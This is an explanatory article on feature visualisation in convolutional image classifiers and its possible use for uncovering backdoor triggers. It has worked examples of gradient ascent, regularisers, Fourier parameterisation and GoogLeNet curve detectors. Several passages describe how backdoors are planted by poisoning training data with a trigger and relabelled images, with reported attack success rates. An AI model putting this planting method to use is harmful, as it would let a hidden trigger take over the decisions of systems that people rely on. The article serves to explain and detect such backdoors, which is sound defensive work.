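# Feature visualisation in neural networks and its use in finding hidden backdoor triggers

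## Background: network units, and backdoors with hidden triggers

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying trained neural networks. It uses optimisation to create an image that strongly excites one chosen part of a network, which can give a person an idea of what that part responds to. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea in 2009, and researchers have since applied it mostly to image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier can contain a backdoor, a planted misbehaviour that stays dormant until a secret pattern appears in the input. Feature visualisation might help find a backdoor by producing a picture of this pattern.

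### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network turns these numbers into class scores through a series of layers. Most of the layers consist of filters, which are small blocks of numbers, called weights, that are set during training.

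*Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), works through an example of a filter with 5 × 5 × 3 weights. The filter sits over a 5 × 5 patch of the picture. The computer multiplies each of the patch's 75 pixel values by the matching weight, sums the products and adds a constant. Roughly speaking, the resulting number is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The filter then moves along by one pixel and the computer repeats the calculation. One filter produces a 28 × 28 grid of numbers, one for each position, and six filters produce six grids.

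Each number in a grid is the output of one neuron, called the neuron's activation. A channel is the set of all neurons that apply the same filter at different positions, so the layer in the example has six channels of 784 neurons each. A unit can be either a single neuron or a whole channel. To get one activation for a channel, researchers usually average over its positions. Because the neurons in a channel share a filter, the layer has only 456 weights, counting the constants. It would have more than 14 million if each of its 4,704 neurons had a separate weight for every input number.

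The layers are stacked, with a simple function between them, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this function, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, gives the general step as a₁ = φ(w₁a₀ + b₁), where a₀ is the image, w₁ and b₁ are the weights and constants of the first layer, φ is the simple function and a₁ is the resulting list of activations. The second layer does the same to a₁, and so on. A second layer of 5 × 5 filters takes the six grids as its input, so each of its neurons depends on a 9 × 9 patch of the original picture, and deeper neurons depend on larger patches. Li and colleagues note that first-layer filters often come to detect edges at some angle or contrasting colours, while deeper ones tend to detect larger structures such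 as eyes or letters.

The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A final function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The probability of a class can therefore rise even when its own logit stays the same. For example, if a classifier has only two classes, both with a logit of 2, each has a probability of 50%. If one logit drops to 0, the probability of the other class rises to 88%. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, created images that raise the logit of a class. When they tried raising the probability instead, the images were poor.

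Much of the research on feature visualisation used convolutional networks. Transformers, a different kind of network, have replaced them in much of computer vision since 2021, but *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, still counts convolutional networks as a cornerstone of the field.

### The gradient with respect to the pixels

A computer can calculate how much any activation in a network would change if one pixel value changed slightly. The gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels is the list of these rates of change, one for each pixel value in the image.

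Simonyan and colleagues explain it with a simplified classifier whose score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values, S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image, w a list of weights and b a constant. The score rises when pixel values with positive weights increase or those with negative weights decrease. A real network is far from a weighted sum, but for small changes to a given image it behaves almost like one, with the gradient at that image taking the place of w. If the gradient's entry for a pixel's red value is 0.3, raising that value by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.03.

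Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the layers. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights for a fixed set of images, whereas feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It changes the image in many small steps because the approximation holds only close to the current image.

### Three ways of studying a unit

The simplest way to learn what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of real images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most, called its dataset examples. These can be very varied, and a researcher can also look at images that activate the unit only moderately. However, dataset examples don't establish what in an image activates the unit. If the top twenty photographs for a unit all show skiers on snow, the unit might respond to the skiers, to the snow, or to bright slopes in general.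 The search is also limited to images already in the collection.

Attribution starts with a given image and marks the pixels that mattered to an activation or a class score. Simonyan and colleagues did this with the gradient. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute rate of change among its three colour values and drew the results as a map. The maps contained information about where objects were. The team used them to enter a 2013 contest in locating objects and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although nobody had trained their network on object positions. An attribution map only shows which pixels mattered in the image that someone chose to put in.

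Feature visualisation can start from random noise instead of an existing picture. The computer follows the gradient until the chosen unit is highly active. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that this separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. In the skiing example, if snow alone activates the unit, the optimisation does not favour images that include a skier. They also acknowledge that dataset examples have an advantage, because optimisation generally produces one extreme image and may show only part of what the unit responds to.

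### Backdoors, triggers and target classes

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier. The network sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. If someone pastes a small smiley-face sticker onto any photograph, the network labels the photograph "bullfrog".

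The sticker is the trigger and "bullfrog" is the target class. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the network assigns to the target class. For this backdoor, it was 95.8%. According to *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), researchers judge backdoors mainly by this rate. They consider it alongside clean accuracy, the accuracy on images without the trigger, which fell by only 2.9 percentage points after Casper and colleagues planted this backdoor and eleven others.

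Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, define a backdoor as a hidden pattern, trained into a network, that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if the trigger is in the input. In practice the trigger does not always work, as the 95.8% figure shows. They distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial example, which is an image altered slightly, usually with the help of gradients, so that a normal network gets it wrong. An adversarial alteration typically works on only one image and requires no tampering with the network, whereas the same backdoor trigger works on many images. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because some adversarial patterns also work on many images.

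Triggers can take forms other than stickers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes networks with triggers that tint the whole picture, as a photo filter does, and others with a coloured shape that works only on objects of one class or only in one part of the image. It is the final report of TrojAI, a multi-year programme on backdoors, also called trojans, run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Backdoors usually enter through altered training data. An attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training images and changes their labels to the target class, and the network learns to associate the two during ordinary training.

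### Why a test set misses a backdoor

Researchers usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled images not used in training. If the test set is ten thousand ordinary photographs with no smiley stickers, the network can classify every one correctly and still classify a photograph with the sticker as a bullfrog.

Gu and colleagues measured how little shows. They began with a network that reads handwritten digits, and used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. In 90 variants of the attack, one for each pair of true digit and false label, the error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a normal network. On images with the bright pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. They went on to a detector of US traffic signs, with a sticker that turned stop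 signs into speed-limit signs:

| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the sticker labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow-square sticker | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb sticker | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower sticker | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The network with the flower backdoor did slightly better on clean signs than the normal one. The bomb backdoor lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, but a buyer with no normal version for comparison would probably take that for an ordinary weakness. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

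Casper and colleagues point out that dataset examples and attribution can reveal a trigger only if someone already has images that contain it. Even with such images, attribution may not help much. When Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution tools on them, most struggled to mark the trigger better than a simple edge detector did.

A method that generates its own inputs may find the trigger without a picture of the sticker, because the association between sticker and bullfrog is stored in the network's weights, which can be inspected directly. The smiley sticker raises the bullfrog logit, so if a computer alters an image step by step to raise that logit, the changes may come to resemble a smiley. They could also come to resemble a bullfrog, which raises the same logit, or noise that no person could interpret. The gradient does not distinguish a planted association from one learned from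 ordinary training data.

### Three questions about a suspect network

"Finding a backdoor" can mean three different things, and the evidence on them differs enough that they are worth keeping apart.

One question is whether the network has a backdoor at all. An inspector can sometimes answer this without any idea of the trigger. Some teams in TrojAI looked only for statistical oddities in the weights and never ran the network on an input. Reese and colleagues report that this worked best on smaller models, and when the teams had a set of other models for comparison. False alarms were a persistent problem, because a badly trained network also misclassifies consistently. Normal networks also learn shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass, which an attacker may be able to exploit much like a planted trigger. Published success rates also call for caution. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and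 colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on handwritten digits or on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet.

Another question is what the trigger is, and in the running example the only right answer is a smiley sticker. The usual approach is trigger reconstruction, which uses optimisation to search for an input change that sets off the suspected backdoor. This search can succeed without identifying the actual trigger. Wang and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign images of every other class to a given target class, and they warn that the result may differ in size and appearance from the attacker's pattern. A coloured smudge that makes the network classify every photograph as a bullfrog is good evidence of a backdoor,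 but a person looking at it may be unable to identify the sticker.

Gu and colleagues also examined which internal parts of their networks represent the trigger. In the digit networks, they found first-layer filters that seemed dedicated to detecting the bright pixels. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was present. These neurons affected the network's behaviour. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the neurons' input weights by 20 and then retrained the network on Swedish signs, accuracy on signs with the sticker was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, but by less, from 74.9% to 68.3%.

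However, they had located the neurons by comparing average activations on images with and without the sticker, so they needed to know the trigger beforehand. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger has to choose units another way, and there may be no single unit that detects it. Casper and colleagues expect networks to generally recognise a trigger through a pattern of activity across several neurons.

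## GoogLeNet: how an image is optimised to excite a chosen unit

*Going Deeper With Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2015) introduced GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 22 layers. For *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made a picture for every channel in a version trained on ImageNet. The network has more than 5,000 channels across nine convolutional layers, according to *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on the method. Making the pictures required almost no information beyond the network's weights, which may be nearly all that someone looking for an unknown trigger has.

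### The optimisation problem

The aim is to find an image x that gives the chosen unit a high activation, a(x), and that a person can still make sense of. The usual way to write this is

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

where argmax means "the x for which the expression in brackets is largest". R(x) is a regulariser, for example a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, and the number λ sets how heavily it counts against the activation.

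No formula gives x* for a real network, so the computer approaches it in steps. It calculates the gradient of the bracketed expression with respect to the pixels, written ∇, and moves the image a little way along it:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε∇[a(xₜ) − λR(xₜ)]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and ε is the step size. This procedure, gradient ascent, leads at best to a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve. A very different image might excite the unit more.

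An image of only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(3x₁ − 4x₂), where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Wherever the activation is above zero, its gradient is (3, −4). In place of a penalty, this example has a limit: the image's length, √(x₁² + x₂²), may not exceed 1. When a step goes over the limit, the computer divides both pixel values by the length. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at (0.2, 0), the first steps are:

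| Step | Image after the step | Length | Image after rescaling | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0) | 0.20 | no change | 0.6 |
| 1 | (0.5, −0.4) | 0.64 | no change | 3.1 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.8) | 1.13 | (0.707, −0.707) | 4.95 |
| 3 | (1.007, −1.107) | 1.50 | (0.673, −0.740) | 4.98 |

Further steps bring the image closer to (0.6, −0.8), where the activation reaches its maximum of 5. That image is the unit's weight vector, (3, −4), divided by its length. So for a unit in the first layer, feature visualisation only recovers the filter, which a researcher could have printed directly. It becomes useful in deeper layers, where a unit's weights apply to the outputs of other units and don't form a picture.

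Without the limit, every step would add 2.5 to the activation and the process would never end. A penalty can replace the limit. If R(x) is the squared length and λ is 2.5, the best image is again (0.6, −0.8), and a smaller λ gives the same pattern with larger values. The starting point also matters. At (−0.2, 0), the weighted sum is −0.6, so the unit outputs zero and would still output zero after any small change. The gradient is therefore zero, and the image never changes.

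Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, used the rescaling version, starting from random pixels and rescaling the image after each step to the average length of the training images. Their networks were small and trained on either 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits or 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They tried nine random starts for each unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function that could have many local maxima. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or units in these networks tended to have one dominant pattern.

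In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a large convolutional classifier and penalised the squared length of the image. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result. The pictures were recognisable, though a single picture often combined several aspects of a class.

### Which activation to raise

The same procedure works for any number that the network computes. These are the main choices in *Feature Visualization*:

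| Objective | What the computer raises |
|---|---|
| Neuron | The activation at one position of one channel |
| Channel | The activation of a channel, summed over all positions |
| Layer | The sum of the squares of all activations in a layer |
| Class logit | The raw score of one class |

Olah and colleagues mostly used the channel objective. A network can contain millions of neurons, but those in one channel share a filter, so a single picture can represent all of them. Even so, *Learned Features* calculates that it would take more than 50,000 images to show, for each channel of GoogLeNet, one picture for high activation, one for strongly negative activation, and eight real photographs.

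An image optimised for a whole channel usually fills with copies of one pattern, because the channel has neurons centred near every pixel and the objective includes all of them. When the image is optimised for a single neuron, some parts strongly affect the activation and others barely do, and it is hard to tell which are which. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) addresses this by giving every pixel an opacity as well as a colour and placing the image over a new random background at each step. The optimisation maximises the activation multiplied by (1 − average opacity), which favours mostly transparent images. Only the parts that contribute to the activation should remain visible.

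The layer objective comes from *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog. The team started with a photograph and changed it to raise the activity of a whole layer, measured by the sum of its squared activations. The gradient of a squared activation is twice the activation times its gradient, so the units that are already most active influence the change most. If part of a cloud weakly activates units that respond to birds, the next image has a slightly more birdlike cloud, which activates them more strongly. After enough rounds, a detailed bird appears in the sky. The team released its code two weeks later in *DeepDream* (2015), and researchers now use that name for the objective.

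The post also contained class pictures made from random noise. Those for "dumbbell" showed a muscular arm attached to the weights. The team suggested that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. This is an early example of a class picture exposing an unintended association, though unlike a backdoor, nobody had planted it.

For classes, there is also the choice between the logit and the probability. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, give another possible reason, besides the influence of the other logits, for the poor images that Simonyan and colleagues got from probabilities. If sᵢ is the probability of class i and aᵢ its logit, then

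∇sᵢ = sᵢ(∇aᵢ − Σⱼ sⱼ∇aⱼ)

When the image is still noise, sᵢ might be 0.001, and this factor makes the gradient a thousand times smaller. The logarithm of the probability has the same gradient without this factor, and the survey reports that optimising it works well. Olah and colleagues tried a similar reformulation and found it no better than the plain probability. The weakness of optimising the logit is that other logits can rise with it. In the survey's example, an image optimised for "hartebeest", a kind of antelope, is likely to activate the "impala" output strongly as well, and may not show what distinguishes the two.

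A researcher can also choose a direction, a weighted combination of the units in a layer. This matters if a network recognises a trigger through several units together. *Probing the Probes* (2025) raises (f(x) · v)/‖f(x)‖, where f(x) is the list of the layer's activations and v the list of weights. This value is largest when the activations are in the same proportions as the weights. There are infinitely many directions, however. Olah and colleagues tried random ones, which often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units did.

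### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

If λ is zero in a real network, gradient ascent generally raises the activation, but the image is useless to a person. Nguyen and colleagues give a typical example in their survey. Starting from random pixels, they raised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an older ImageNet classifier. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but nobody could have recognised one in it. The image consisted of high-frequency patterns, in which the colours changed sharply from one pixel to the next.

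Part of the reason is that an image has so many numbers. Suppose an image has 3,072 of them and the gradient's entries have an average size of 0.3. Changing every number by only 0.01, in whichever direction helps, raises the activation by roughly 3,072 × 0.3 × 0.01, or about 9. The helpful direction can differ between neighbouring pixels, so the change looks like faint static. Drawing a pepper would require thousands of pixels to change in a coordinated way, and nothing in the objective rewards this. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, add that gradients often have large high-frequency components, while natural images consist mainly of low frequencies.

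The same effect underlies adversarial examples. If the computer adjusts a photograph of a school bus to raise the score for "ostrich", a change too small to notice can alter the label. One difference, according to *Learned Features*, is that feature visualisation often starts from noise.

Another cause is that in many layers the filter moves by two pixels at a time instead of one, which makes the next grid smaller. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* how this can spread the gradient unevenly across pixels. A filter three pixels wide that moves in steps of two covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixel 3 contributes to two neurons and pixel 4 to only one. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels contribute to four neurons and others to one. During backpropagation, the pixels with more connections tend to receive more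 of the gradient, which forms a regular checkerboard. Several such layers can add checkerboards at different scales.

Odena and colleagues also found a less regular kind of noise, which they attribute to max pooling. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small group, so only that activation receives any gradient. They suggest that uneven gradients might make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, since a few pixels would have an outsized influence, but they did not test this.

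Olah and colleagues do not consider the noise fully explained. They report that carefully tuning the step size does not remove it. After a very long optimisation, some of what the unit detects tends to appear, but noise still dominates the image.

### Penalties on high frequencies

The most direct remedy is to make noise expensive. Total variation, a common choice for R(x), adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

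R(x) = Σ (|xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ|)

where i and j are the row and column of a pixel. A row of six pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5. The row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which contains one clean edge, has a total variation of 1. The penalty favours the edge over the noise, but it favours a blank row over both, so it also weakens edges that the unit really responds to.

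Blurring the image a little at every step has a similar effect. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) used blurring among several new regularisers, and its pictures were clearer than earlier ones. The update becomes xₜ₊₁ = r(xₜ) + ε∇a(xₜ), where r is the blur. The blur weakens narrow patterns at each step, so they survive only if the gradient restores them as quickly. Some researchers have replaced the blur with a bilateral filter, which smooths areas of similar colour and mostly preserves edges.

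According to the survey, these methods essentially correct the local statistics of an image. A picture for "bell pepper" has plausible colours and textures, but it may show several scattered pieces of pepper. This could be because the network never learned the shape of a whole pepper or because the method failed to draw it, and it is difficult to know which. Either way, adding another piece of shiny green skin is an easy way to raise the activation.

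### Random shifts, scalings and rotations

Another remedy is to shift, scale or rotate the image by a small random amount before each step. The computer runs the transformed image through the network and uses the gradient to update the original. Over many steps, this approximately raises the average activation across all the transformed versions.

Shifting the image between steps suppresses fine noise. If the pixels in a row alternate between 0 and 1, a one-pixel shift turns every 0 into a 1 and vice versa. A pattern that raised the activation at one position may lower it at the next, so the changes tend to cancel. A dog's ear forty pixels wide is almost the same after the shift. The checkerboards in the gradient also cancel, because they stay fixed to the network's grid while the image moves. Odena and colleagues demonstrated this with DeepDream, where the artefacts were severe when the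 network was always applied at the same position and weaker when its position changed at each step.

### Optimising waves instead of pixels

The computer can adjust the pixel values directly, or it can adjust other numbers from which it calculates the pixels, provided that the gradient can pass back through that calculation. Researchers call this choice of numbers a parameterisation of the image.

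Olah and colleagues used a Fourier parameterisation, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of smooth stripes with a certain width and angle, and a coefficient sets its strength and the position of its stripes. Narrower stripes mean a higher frequency. Any picture can be described exactly this way, so the parameterisation alone excludes no images. It becomes useful when each coefficient is multiplied by a factor that shrinks as frequency increases.

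*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026), which uses the technique to picture a hidden class inside an attacked classifier, gives the factor explicitly:

κ = 1 / max(ρ, 1/max(H, W))^α

Here ρ is the frequency of the wave, H and W are the height and width of the image in pixels, and α controls how steeply the factor falls. The inner maximum prevents division by zero for the wave of frequency zero, which is the image's average brightness. With α = 1, a wave that repeats every 32 pixels has a factor of 32, and one that repeats every 2 pixels has a factor of 2. If the computer changes both coefficients by the same amount, the 32-pixel wave changes sixteen times as much in the image. Large shapes therefore form earlier than fine detail, which accumulates slowly.

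A more general reason to optimise wave coefficients instead of pixel values is that neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so changing one pixel alone is unnatural. Wave coefficients do not depend on each other in this way. The three colour values of a pixel are also correlated, since a brighter pixel tends to have more red, green and blue. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training images and replaced the three colours with three uncorrelated mixtures of them.

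They found that the pictures looked much better and developed faster, but caution that a fair comparison is difficult because each version needs its own settings. It is also unclear whether the method only speeds up gradient ascent, which would eventually produce the same image without it, or changes which local maximum gradient ascent reaches. The parameterisation reduced noise even when they switched off every other regulariser, which suggests that it changes the maximum. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* supports this view in general terms, noting that a new parameterisation can enlarge the region of starting points that lead to a given solution. MACO, a later variant used in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), fixes the strength of every wave and optimises only where its stripes fall.

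A more restrictive option in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* is a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. This small network takes the coordinates (x, y) of a point and outputs its colour (r, g, b). The computer adjusts the CPPN's weights to excite the chosen unit. Applying the CPPN to a finer grid of points gives the same picture at a higher resolution. Because every weight affects the whole image, the main shapes appear first and the details later. The results resemble paintings made with coloured light. Their look depends heavily on the CPPN's design, with deeper ones producing finer detail, so part of what a person sees comes from the CPPN rather than the unit.

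### The 2017 recipe

For most pictures in *Feature Visualization*, the team combined the Fourier parameterisation and uncorrelated colours with random transformations. They ran 2,560 steps of Adam, a widely used form of gradient ascent that adjusts the step size separately for each number, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step, the computer calculated the image from its coefficients and then:

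1. added a border of 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges;
2. shifted the image by up to 16 pixels;
3. scaled it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05;
4. rotated it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5;
5. shifted it again, by up to 8 pixels;
6. cropped off the border.

It then ran the image through GoogLeNet, measured the activation and sent the gradient back through all of these operations to the coefficients. Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* describes the pictures as progressing through the layers from edges to textures, patterns, parts of objects and whole objects.

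The method also works on other architectures, with some changes. Zhu and Cangelosi ran a similar procedure for 1,000 steps on three convolutional classifiers and a vision transformer. For the class "ladybug", the images for all four models showed red-and-black spotted patterns. The transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, tested which of the old remedies still help in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a network that generates images. Reducing the high frequencies in the gradient matched or improved nearly every result. Penalising total variation and blurring the gradient helped with single channels but gave worse results for features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. Even with these remedies, every optimisation that started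 from nothing ended in noise. Starting from an image that the network had generated with the target feature turned up solved this problem. They judged the results by eye, on about thirty channels and thirty features, so the exact settings may not carry over to other networks.

### Generator networks and the price of a strong prior

All of the remedies so far are priors that someone devised by hand. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a learned one. They took a generator, a network trained to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic ImageNet-style picture, and connected its output to the classifier under study. The computer adjusted only the list, known as the code:

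y* = argmax [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

where y is the code and G(y) the picture that the generator makes from it. They set λ to 0.005 and kept each number in the code within a range based on real images. The pictures were far more realistic than earlier ones, with single, coherent objects. Interestingly, the team found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was. A high activation is therefore no evidence that a visualisation is a good one.

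The content of a realistic picture could come from the classifier or from the generator. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each on 2,000 classes. Half of the classes contained ordinary photographs and half contained altered ones. They cut the altered photographs into quarters and reassembled them at random for the first classifier, swapped their colour channels for the second, and blurred them for the third. They used the same generator with all three classifiers. Pictures for the ordinary classes looked normal, while pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail.

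They also looked into why some pictures seemed incomplete. For "school bus", the method often drew a bus partly out of view. Only 2% of the training photographs in that class showed a standard view of the whole bus. When the team moved such photographs into a separate class and trained a new classifier, the picture for the new class was a complete bus with wheels and windows.

These experiments are encouraging for anyone hoping to find a backdoor, because the pictures showed peculiarities of the training data without access to it. According to the 2019 survey, swapped colours could result from a programming error that accuracy scores might not reveal. But every image in an altered class had the peculiarity in these tests, whereas a backdoor trigger might be present in only a small fraction of the images with the target label.

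The generator was trained on the internal activations of CaffeNet, and its pictures got worse the more the classifier's design differed from CaffeNet's. It also produced poor pictures of human and animal faces. Its most important limit is that the search can only find pictures the generator is able to produce.

Olah and colleagues place these methods on a scale by the strength of their prior. Optimisation without any prior is at the weak end and produces adversarial noise. A search through real photographs is at the strong end, and its results are realistic but don't isolate the cause of an activation. Frequency penalties and random transformations are towards the weak end, and generators are close to photographs. If an inspector doesn't know the trigger is a smiley sticker, a weak prior might leave it lost in noise. A generator, which has a strong prior, might replace the sticker with something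 more common in photographs, such as a round yellow flower, and the inspector couldn't tell from the picture alone that this had happened.

### Showing several sides of a unit

Even a clear image may show only part of what a unit responds to. Repeating the process may not reveal the rest, because different random starts often lead to similar images, as they did for Erhan and colleagues. Olah and colleagues therefore optimise several images at once, using an objective that also favours differences between them.

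They measure difference with a tool from artistic style transfer, the Gram matrix. For each picture, it records how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

The sum runs over all positions (x, y), and i and j are two channels. Since it adds up all positions, the matrix reflects which patterns occur together and ignores where in the picture they are. Two pictures with the same texture in different places count as similar. The diversity term compares the matrices of all pairs of pictures a and b:

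C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} (vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b)) / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

where vec writes a matrix out as a single list. Each fraction is 1 if two matrices have the same proportions and smaller if they differ. The computer raises C together with the activations.

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In one picture, the first channel has activations (2, 0) and the second has (0, 1), so the matrix entries are 4, 0, 0, 1. In another picture, the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the entries are 1, 0, 0, 4. The fraction is 8/17, or about 0.47, and because the sum counts the pair in both orders, C is −0.94. Two identical pictures would give −2, so the differing pair would score higher if both pairs excited the chosen unit equally.

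For one GoogLeNet channel, the picture made without the diversity term contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had the texture of fur. Real photographs that activated the channel were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another channel responded to several kinds of ball.

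The diversity term can also mislead, because pushing the pictures to differ may add things that the unit does not respond to, such as stray eyes. It also does not separate the variants neatly. A person might want one picture of a football and one of a tennis ball, but the method does not sort images by these categories. For some units, the varied pictures have no common theme, as with one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

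### The same recipe on a model of the brain

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied much of the 2017 method to a model that predicts brain scans. TRIBE v2 uses the internal activations of a video network to estimate activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of a person's brain. Bladon and Bent optimised still images in a Fourier parameterisation for 3,000 steps, with five random starts for each of seven brain regions. They avoided using a generator because a face in the picture might then come from the generator rather than the model.

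Raising the activation of one region tended to raise the activation of many others, so the team subtracted the average predicted activation of the rest of the brain, along with a small penalty on the strength of the waves. For the primary visual cortex, which responds to edges, the images were full of small edges at various angles. For a region that responds to faces, all five images had eyes, noses or jaw outlines, although the team had replaced one with the clearest face the method had ever produced.

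The best greyscale image gave the face region a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. In colour, the figure rose only slightly, to 0.343, and the image had noise-like texture on top of the face, so even when an image is recognisable, some of its activation can come from noise.

The images for a region that responds to scenes and buildings were less helpful. All five consisted of parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent declined to interpret as architecture. They knew from decades of neuroscience what the region should respond to. Someone without this knowledge might have recognised the faces but probably could not have guessed "scenes" from the lines.

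## Curve detectors and CLIP's multimodal neurons: what the pictures have revealed

Researchers had long studied the brain regions that Bladon and Bent pictured, but not GoogLeNet's channels, so the pictures of those channels were at first only hypotheses about what each one responds to. They have since checked some of these hypotheses by other means, most thoroughly for ten channels that respond to curves.

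### From edges to objects

Individual channels illustrate the progression from edges to whole objects in *Feature Visualization*. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 channels in the first five layers of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, into families such as lines, curves and fur. It does so using the pictures, dataset examples and the weights between layers. The deeper examples in this table come from *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the same network.

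| Layer | Channels | What activates them |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 (first) | Most | Edges at one angle, or contrasting colours |
| conv2d2 (third) | About a quarter | A single long line |
| mixed3b (fifth) | 372 | Whiskers pointing left |
| mixed4a | 143 | The texture of fur |
| mixed4c | One channel | Cars, with windows above wheels |
| mixed5a | 9 | Several kinds of ball |

The order is only a tendency. Channel 143 responds to a texture, although some channels in the previous layer already respond to crude heads.

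The weights show how each stage builds on the one before. Many first-layer filters come in pairs that are negatives of each other, so one responds to an edge that is dark on the left and the other to the same edge when it is dark on the right. A second-layer channel with positive weights for both filters responds to the edge either way. A channel in mixed3a responds to circles because it has strong weights for the conv2d2 channels that respond to small curves and a tiny circle.

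A person might have guessed most of these features in advance. An exception is a family in mixed3a that activates when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. These channels confused the team at first, but they make sense as a cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. Finding an unexpected feature is encouraging for the search for triggers, because an inspector doesn't know in advance what a trigger will look like.

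The *Overview* compares a picture to a variable name in a computer program, which is easier to remember than a number but does not fully describe what it stands for. The team spent only a few minutes on some channels. They also found curve detectors and the fine-detail family in other classifiers, but *Zoom In* calls this evidence anecdotal.

### The hypothesis about curves

In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether single units respond to anything meaningful. Sceptics suspected that an apparent object detector might only respond to a texture that often accompanies the object. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose curves as a test case because artificial curves are easy to draw and the relevant units are only a few layers deep. They studied ten channels in mixed3b and did the most laborious experiments on channel 379.

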